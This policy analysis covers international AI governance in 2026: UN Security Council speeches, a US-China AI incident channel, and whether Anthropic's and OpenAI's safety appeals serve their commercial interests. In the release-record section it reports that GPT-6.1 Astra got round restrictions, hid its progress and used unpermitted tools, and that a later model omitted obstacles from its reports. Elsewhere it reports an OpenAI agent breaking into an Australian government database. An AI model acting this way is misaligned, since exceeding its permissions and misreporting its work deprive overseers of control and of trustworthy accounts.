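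In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger statement about loss of control. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

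The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay is better evidence than a diplomat's speech that people near the top take the danger seriously. It also counts against Goldstein's expectation that Beijing would be interested in safeguards mostly as a way to hold the United States back. But an essay doesn't bind the government, and a leadership that fears losing control of AI might respond by controlling Chinese companies more tightly while giving foreigners no access to them.

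### Britain, France and Russia

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the executives were saying it "cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world", and that governments had to listen "because they are right". He wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe and that companies are open about it, and to get better at preventing accidents. Kratsios treated global rules as a threat to AI's benefits, but Miliband argued that people will get the full benefits only once regulation is in place, according to Shang and Tan. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards.

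Barrot went further than either executive's list, telling the Council that companies must not develop AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks. He also wanted stronger oversight and a global governance mechanism.

President Macron had been more ambivalent the day before. He told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry, and should be able to audit the systems it uses instead of depending on "a handful of private actors", Xinhua reported. He also said that a global race to build frontier models had already begun and that France meant to take part. An independent French capacity to audit models would help everyone, but another competitor at the frontier would make it harder to agree on a slowdown.

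The EU and Britain may be right to call for common rules, but they have been slower to regulate their own companies than their speeches suggest. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. That summer the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the act's transparency rules took effect in August. Britain still has no dedicated AI law.

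Russia's deputy ambassador called human control of AI the first step in reducing its risks. He wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and he wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and limited to governments. Requiring consensus would let any participant block an agreement, and limiting the dialogue to governments would leave little room for the companies that hold most of the evidence.

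Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, that the White House and its allies are alone in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. That is fair for the argument about speed, but the United States has more support for opposing global authority over AI than the headline implies. Russia also wants national control, and in June 34 other countries signed the American statement in favour of AI growth.

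### What countries without frontier companies want

Liberia joined the Council in January 2026 for a two-year term. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said, "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe." Liberia has no frontier AI company and almost no influence over the laboratories where an AI-designed epidemic or an attack on the banking system might begin, but it would bear some of the consequences of either.

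Countries in this position want protection, including quick warnings of accidents abroad that could affect them and compensation of the kind Mottley backed at the Bridgetown summit.

They also want access, which explains the emphasis on building capacity at the Global Dialogue and in Bridgetown. The UN's scientific panel argues that the gap between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. Cheap use of an American chatbot would not close that gap, though local engineers, computing power and regulators might.

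Developing countries also want a say in the rules. The United States and China both appeal to these wishes. Kratsios offered a share in the benefits of American technology, while Fu said that AI belongs to all humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Fu also asked for more representation for developing countries. China would lose little from this, since its models are the easiest for those countries to download and adapt.

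Protecting countries from dangerous AI can conflict with giving them access to it. A rule that kept dangerous open-weight models off the internet would protect Liberia from some attackers but deprive Liberian companies of the most capable free models. A strict limit on frontier models might suit countries that care more about accidents than about the next model, but they would want assurance that the leading countries could not use it to keep them behind. These countries are therefore likely to support common safety rules more readily if the same agreement provides them with computing power, training or money.

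Ukraine has a more immediate reason to want human control. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whose country had been at war for four and a half years, told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and said, "we need peace before we reach that point." Common tests for frontier models would do little to limit such weapons, because a drone can pick its own target with a small program that would fall below any capability threshold, and neither side in a war wants to give up such drones while the other keeps them.

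### What Trump and Xi agreed

The day after the Council met, Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House. Trump said the two countries would hold important discussions on AI. Xi said both had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control and make it serve public welfare, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Altman attended the dinner afterwards, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

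On 26 September the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, wrote that the one-page Chinese statement was light on details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

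The incident channel is close to what the executives had asked the Council for three days earlier. The United States had rejected a global structure, then accepted part of the same idea from China, its main rival, without the UN. An agreement with one government is easier to control and to leave. China is also the only other country with comparable laboratories, so the agreement may matter more for the risk of losing control of AI than a declaration by thirty other countries.

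The channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries, so it would do nothing for Australia if an American AI agent broke into an Australian database again. Unlike the aviation treaty, it also seems to let each government decide whether an event warrants a call.

The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could make agreements ambiguous, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which is a small and so far hypothetical part of the field. A promise to report "super intelligence incidents" might cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on which meaning is used.

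### How Trump's statements changed

Trump described the danger in quite different ways over the ten weeks around the Council meeting. The Associated Press, Xinhua, the Washington Examiner, Reuters and Bloomberg reported his statements.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said or did |
|---|---|
| 14 September | Called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 22 September | Rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI |
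| 24–26 September | Agreed with Xi on an incident channel and further talks |
| 4 October | Announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence |
| Early November | Said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China |
| 19 November | Told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

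By November he was treating the danger as something to manage, but he still opposed strong regulation almost as much as before. Anyone who heard only his remark about guardrails would have expected a bigger change of policy than his remark about robust regulation supports.

The condition Trump attached in early November may be the most useful part of his response for anyone negotiating with him. A rule for American companies alone might not meet it, because China could catch up. A rule that held both countries to the same standard could meet it, but only if the Americans could tell that China was complying. On that reading, Trump's condition requires verification, and sharing best practices, which his science adviser prefers, would not provide it.

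### Why agreement on human control is not agreement on inspection

Speakers at the UN used the phrase to mean different things. Zelenskyy meant that people should decide whom a weapon kills, and Fu's remark about the final decision also concerned the military. Amodei meant that developers must be able to direct and stop a frontier model. A government may mean only that its own officials are in charge, a standard that a model could meet while helping the state spy on its citizens or attack a neighbour.

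The United States and China had agreed to statements about AI before, but without inspections. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, which created no right to inspect anything. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is about as specific as such statements get, but neither country let the other examine its command systems to check compliance.

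The United States and China both have reasons to refuse inspections. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a rival trains its models or what its armed forces use them for. The United States has a lead to protect. China, if it is behind, may not want to reveal by how much, and Fu's speeches stress sovereignty. Most of the technical methods that could reassure both sides without exposing secrets are still only proposals.

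Limits are harder still, because each way of setting them favours one side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries agree never to exceed the current American capability, China catches up in nine months, which Washington would dislike. If both instead stop where they are for a year, the Americans keep their nine-month lead, which Beijing would dislike. Both arrangements are compatible with everything Trump and Xi said about AI in September.

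The incident channel avoids this problem because it doesn't limit anything, which is probably why the two governments could agree on it so quickly. It could still lead to limits later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles nine years later. But the channel will work only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

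## Whether the companies' interests weaken the appeal

Governments that didn't want to act had an easy objection to the appeal, because Amodei and Altman both run companies that could profit from the rules they were asking for. Critics have accused the companies of not meaning what they say, of wanting rules that keep competitors out, and of steering attention towards the dangers and remedies that suit them. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a company could sincerely fear its own models and still propose rules that hurt its rivals, or propose a good rule without fearing its models.

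### The release record

The two men called for pacing frontier AI development. Ten days later, and one day before they addressed the Council, their companies released new models within hours of each other. Both companies kept releasing models through the autumn, with some delays.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Released Claude Opus 5.5 | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
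| Late September | Released Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Released GPT-6.1 Sol but held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The releases of 22 September conflict less with the appeal than their timing suggests. Nolan (2026) points out in *What AI slowdown?* that none of the three models was a frontier model. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Fable 5.1, which it already sold, and cost around 40% less to run than July's Opus 5. OpenAI's two models were cheaper versions of GPT-6 Astra, which had come out before the calls. Amodei had asked companies to improve capabilities more slowly, and these releases mostly cut the price of capabilities that customers already had.

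Cheaper models still matter for safety, because they give more people access to strong abilities and bring in money for the next frontier model. Anthropic partly addressed the misuse problem by giving Opus 5.5 the safeguards it had reserved for Fable 5.1. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

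Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary", but Anthropic decides what is necessary, so the promise is hard to break. Its spending suggests that it does not expect to stop for long. *AI巨头：嘴上喊刹车，脚上踩油门* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Anthropic signed a six-year computing deal worth $13.7 billion on the day Amodei's essay appeared. It also cites The Information's figure of $517 billion in computing commitments over 11 months. The article's details need some caution, because it reported that a model called Opus 5.2 was expected and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 six days later. Anthropic can slow training and still use the computing power to serve customers, but bills of that size would make a long slowdown very expensive.

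Altman's claim that OpenAI has slowed down before has better support, though the clearest case came within a week of his speech. Shortly before its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to 梁 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at the company, said the model had missed OpenAI's thresholds for staying within its authority and for telling users clearly what it had done. When the model couldn't reach a goal in the normal way, it tended to get round restrictions, hide its progress and try tools it had no permission to use.

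The delay did OpenAI some commercial harm, but the company had GPT-6.1 Sol to sell in the meantime and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the problem.

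Some bank analysts thought the delay was good business, 梁 adds, because an agent that caused a data breach could expose OpenAI to claims from large customers and penalties from regulators. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will wait when a model isn't safe to sell, but weaker evidence that it would give up its place at the frontier for everyone else's sake.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois also said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Pausing training is closer to what Amodei asked for than delaying a release, because it slows the models' improvement. How much this pause matters depends on how long it lasted and whether OpenAI would have needed the time anyway.

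A company can race while asking for restraint without being hypocritical if it really is in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders asking governments and rivals to impose the restraint. It reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote six days before the September calls that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Amodei can use the prisoner's dilemma as a defence. Altman gave up part of that defence when he told the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race, so it is fair to judge OpenAI by what it does alone.

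### How safety rules could shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A firm can do this by weakening a rule or by supporting a strict rule that its rivals can't afford to follow.

In a hypothetical example, a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year for testers, lawyers and security staff. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. The start-up would probably close or leave the market.

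The large company might even profit from the law. If ten such start-ups closed and half of their combined $400 million in sales moved to the large company, its revenue would rise by $200 million. At a profit margin of 25%, it would earn an extra $50 million, which is $30 million more than the law costs it. It would break even if it gained a fifth of the start-ups' sales.

The large AI companies are well placed to gain in this way. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington connections that a heavy certification process would require, which start-ups and open-source developers lack. The companies answer that the duties would start only at a capability threshold. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the plans that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind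 published over the summer all target a small class of frontier models, and none calls for a broad crackdown. In the example, a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing, and the large company would lose $20 million and gain no customers.

California's SB 53 already does something similar. It covers only developers of frontier models, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Lawmakers can therefore regulate the leading companies without requiring student projects or small businesses to be certified.

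That protection shrinks over time if the threshold measures capability, because small developers catch up. At the sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with one thirty-sixth of the computing power needed today would reach the same threshold in two years. If the capability is dangerous, that developer should have to meet the safety duties too. But the fixed cost of meeting them could ruin a small developer, even if it was trivial for the first company to reach the threshold. Governments could reduce the damage by paying for the tests or by charging developers according to revenue.

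It also matters who designs the tests. Hassabis proposed a body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which might later become a condition of selling a model. It would have expertise and money from the start, but most of both would come from the companies that would gain most from tests that suit their products. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. It proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, which would reduce the companies' influence over them and could spare small developers the cost of finding their own.

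### The special problem of open-weight models

A threshold does not exempt the developer of a powerful open-weight model, and money may not help it comply. A rule might require developers to cut off dangerous users, update safeguards after release or shut a model down in an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic can do all of this with their closed models, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do it with copies that other people run.

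Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks open-weight models are harder to keep safe for this reason. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, objects that tighter scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture. Supporters of open models like the feature that worries Amodei, because it means no single company controls who may use them.

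Amodei and Sacks can both be right. Developers lose control over copies of open models regardless of Anthropic's financial interests, but Anthropic gains when governments worry about this. Nolan describes both companies as fighting a price war while facing growing competition from cheaper open-weight models. Rules that kept the best open models off the market would relieve some of the pressure on the two companies' prices.

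OpenAI's position is less clear. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to stand on both sides, since his company supports investment in open AI models while selling closed ones. That could be a considered middle position or a way to stay on good terms with both sides.

A fair rule would be based on what an open model can do after users have removed its safeguards. A developer would test the model in that state before publishing it, and could release it if it fell below the danger threshold. Most open models would pass. The few that failed would be the ones that compete most directly with closed frontier models, so the rule would still help OpenAI and Anthropic. But it would rest on a measured danger, and outsiders could repeat the test. A rule that required every developer to be able to recall its model would ban open release, and would deserve Sacks's criticism.

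Opponents of such rules have interests too. Start-up founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event in October welcomed the White House's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). They would save money without safety duties, just as the large companies might profit from badly designed ones.

### The Associated Press analysis

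Four days after the Council meeting, Garance Burke of the Associated Press published an analysis of what the executives had to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety procedures while the market remained unregulated.

Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team now at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that talk of unproven threats put the industry in a more comfortable position and drew attention away from data centres' effect on the environment, hacking incidents, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told Burke, while present dangers get less priority. She pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

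Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial research firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies sold shares and before the November elections, when political power might shift. He also expected the largest companies to build "a wall or a moat" around the industry and use safety as the reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a shorter version of the analysis published on 28 September. Such a barrier doesn't require a law, because smaller competitors may run short of money and computing power if investors and chip suppliers believe the largest companies are the safest to back.

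The companies answered briefly. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. Bourgeois said that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and that this starts with what companies do themselves.

Shoker's criticism is strongest on military AI. Amodei and Altman were speaking to the body responsible for international peace and security, and none of their nine requests dealt directly with AI in weapons or with surveillance. Human oversight could cover weapons, but Altman didn't say so explicitly in the remarks the press reported. Guterres, Fu and Zelenskyy all raised the subject in their speeches to the UN.

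The criticism doesn't fit how the New York meeting dealt with hacking incidents. Barrot called the meeting because of such incidents, and both executives asked for a system to report them. Anthropic also has some record on military use and surveillance. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In October the Defense Department's move to stop using Claude was still among the pressures on the company, according to 虎嗅网's *你放假，AI在进化* (2026). Anthropic would have avoided that dispute if it had only wanted to talk about distant risks.

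France set the agenda, so the two executives did not choose the topic by themselves, and Bengio, who runs neither company, described the same danger in stronger terms. The executives had more influence over which remedies received attention. Bengio asked for licences and compulsory insurance, and Mottley later wanted laboratories to pay for the damage their agents do. The executives requested neither licensing nor liability, although Amodei had proposed binding rules to Washington in June. A government that considered only the companies' proposals would miss the options that could cost the companies most.

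Officials sometimes have to divide their attention and debating time between present and future harms, but one remedy can address both. A reporting system that could have warned Australia about the agent in its health database would help with today's accidents and might give early warning of a worse one. Limiting surveillance or data centres' use of water and power requires separate laws, and testing frontier models would not help with either.

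### Bills, lobbying and donations

The companies' positions on bills are better evidence than their speeches, because a bill can impose duties on them. Anthropic has been fairly consistent. It supported transparency laws in three states and then asked for binding federal rules. OpenAI's position has changed a good deal. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that AI should be licensed. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required safety plans and a way to shut models down, but no licence. In 2026 OpenAI backed four California bills.

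OpenAI's 2024 position counts against Altman, since he had asked for a strong law and his company then fought a milder one. The 2026 bills count in his favour to the extent that they would make OpenAI do things it wasn't already doing. A company gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does, though such a law still prevents it from stopping later.

Anthropic and OpenAI have rapidly increased their lobbying from a low base. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same period. Anthropic alone outspent the chip maker Nvidia in the second quarter, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby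 Nvidia in Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the industry's spending rose again in the third quarter as regulation looked more likely. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than Anthropic and OpenAI together had spent in the previous six months.

These totals show how much the companies lobbied, not whether they lobbied for or against regulation. The Norwegian summary describes the leading AI companies as trying to limit regulation, but a company that wanted a strict law would also have to hire lobbyists.

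*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI labs' lobbying included antitrust, which could serve either safety or the companies' commercial interests. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more. An honest agreement to slow frontier development might need an exemption, but so would a cartel, and two companies in a price war have an obvious reason to want an exemption. Governments could tell the two kinds of agreement apart by their terms. An exemption would be of little use to a cartel if it only let companies agree on safety thresholds, required them to publish the agreement, and did not cover prices or ordinary products.

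Much more money has gone into elections. Donors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave over $180 million before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which don't name their donors. The centre, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, compares the effort to the cryptocurrency industry's spending against strict oversight.

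The total includes money from donors with opposing aims. Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz are among the main backers of Leading the Future, which prefers a light national framework to state laws and has campaigned against the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That donation is consistent with what Amodei told the Council. OpenAI's position is awkward because Brockman, one of its founders, has helped fund the campaign against that legislator while Altman, its chief executive, asks the world for safeguards. Brockman gave his own money and can disagree with Altman, but governments will reasonably wonder which of them represents the company's position.

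This spending is a problem for democracy even if every dollar supports good policy. Altman told the Council that accountable governments should make the most important decisions, but large donations from AI companies make those governments less independent of the companies they are supposed to oversee.

### The plans to sell shares

In June 2026, both companies confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Within the same two weeks, they also published warnings about AI and released their most powerful models to date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's share sale could value the company at nearly a trillion dollars.

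A warning can raise a company's value by advertising how powerful its product is and how responsible its managers are, which is roughly Rolfes's theory. It can also lower that value, because investors pay less for a company whose products a government may block. The warning alone does not show which effect the company expected.

The two companies' plans then diverged. Altman told Fortune in mid-September that a public share sale would be badly timed while worries about AI safety were growing. According to 梁, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect the sale in 2027. OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If the September warnings were meant to help OpenAI go public, they failed, though they may still have impressed private investors.

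Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October. Fortune reported that public shareholders will have almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't easily force Anthropic to abandon a slowdown, and its founders have less to gain personally from a high share price than most founders do. Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and lenders and suppliers can put pressure on a company without having a vote.

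### Why a self-interested speaker can be right

A person's motive for making a claim does not affect whether the claim is true. Leaders of the young American aviation industry pressed for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they believed the business could not grow while the public was afraid to fly. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the rules helped both the industry and its passengers.

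Motive affects how much a listener should learn from the statement. Suppose, for illustration, that a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models will be gravely dangerous. If Altman would give the same warning whether or not that was true, his speech should leave the minister's estimate at 10%. If he is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 25%. The speech should not make the minister less worried in either case, so it is a mistake to treat a commercial motive as proof that the danger is invented.

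The minister also doesn't have to rely on the executives. The British institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the UN panel's account of the Hugging Face attack and METR's reviews would give reasons for concern even if Amodei and Altman had made no appeal. METR depends on companies for access, and Bengio has a public position to defend, so none of these sources is perfectly neutral. But they don't share the companies' interest in selling models. Delangue, whose business would suffer from limits on open models, also asked for mandatory reporting of incidents.

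The executives' interests matter more for their proposed remedies than for their warnings about risk. A government can test whether a model escapes its controls, but setting the threshold for a licence involves deciding who bears the cost. Companies know a great deal about how expensive a rule would be, but they also have a reason to describe that cost in a way that suits them.

### Evidence that could separate sincerity from strategy

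Useful evidence of the companies' sincerity has to come from choices that a sincere company and a calculating one would make differently. Both would give another speech, release another low-priced model, or spend another million dollars on lobbying for an undisclosed position, so those actions would prove very little.

One such choice arises when a strict bill is close to passing. A company acting only from self-interest can praise regulation for years and then oppose the bill over technical flaws. A sincere company will sometimes have good objections too, so the test is whether it offers amendments that keep the bill's main duties and supports the bill once lawmakers accept them. Both companies also favour American national standards over differing state rules. A single standard would save them money even if their concern about safety is sincere, but a company that accepted a weak national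 law in return for abolishing stronger state laws would give its critics good evidence that it was putting its own interests first.

The companies' treatment of smaller competitors would also help show their motives. A company that wanted safety without protection from competition should be willing to help pay for start-ups' tests and to allow weak open-weight models. Anthropic's motive for requesting a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations is hard to interpret. The company expected the change to affect itself more than most, which suggests sincerity, but a lower threshold would also cover smaller developers who can less easily afford to comply.

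A delay would be most convincing if it continued after a rival had released a better model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it had other strong models to sell, and Anthropic's delay in November lasted only six weeks. If either company kept a finished model off the market for several months while losing customers, and outside evaluators confirmed that safety was the reason, the decision would be hard to explain as marketing.

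Readers can test the companies' support for rules by how they report incidents, without waiting for a new law. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, both companies supported compulsory disclosure of data breaches caused by AI agents, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI's agent had entered the Australian government's system in June, and the company told the government in September, though it may not have known about the intrusion for all of that time. Last Week in AI reported at the end of September that OpenAI had since disclosed nine incidents of misaligned behaviour by its models, more than any law then required.
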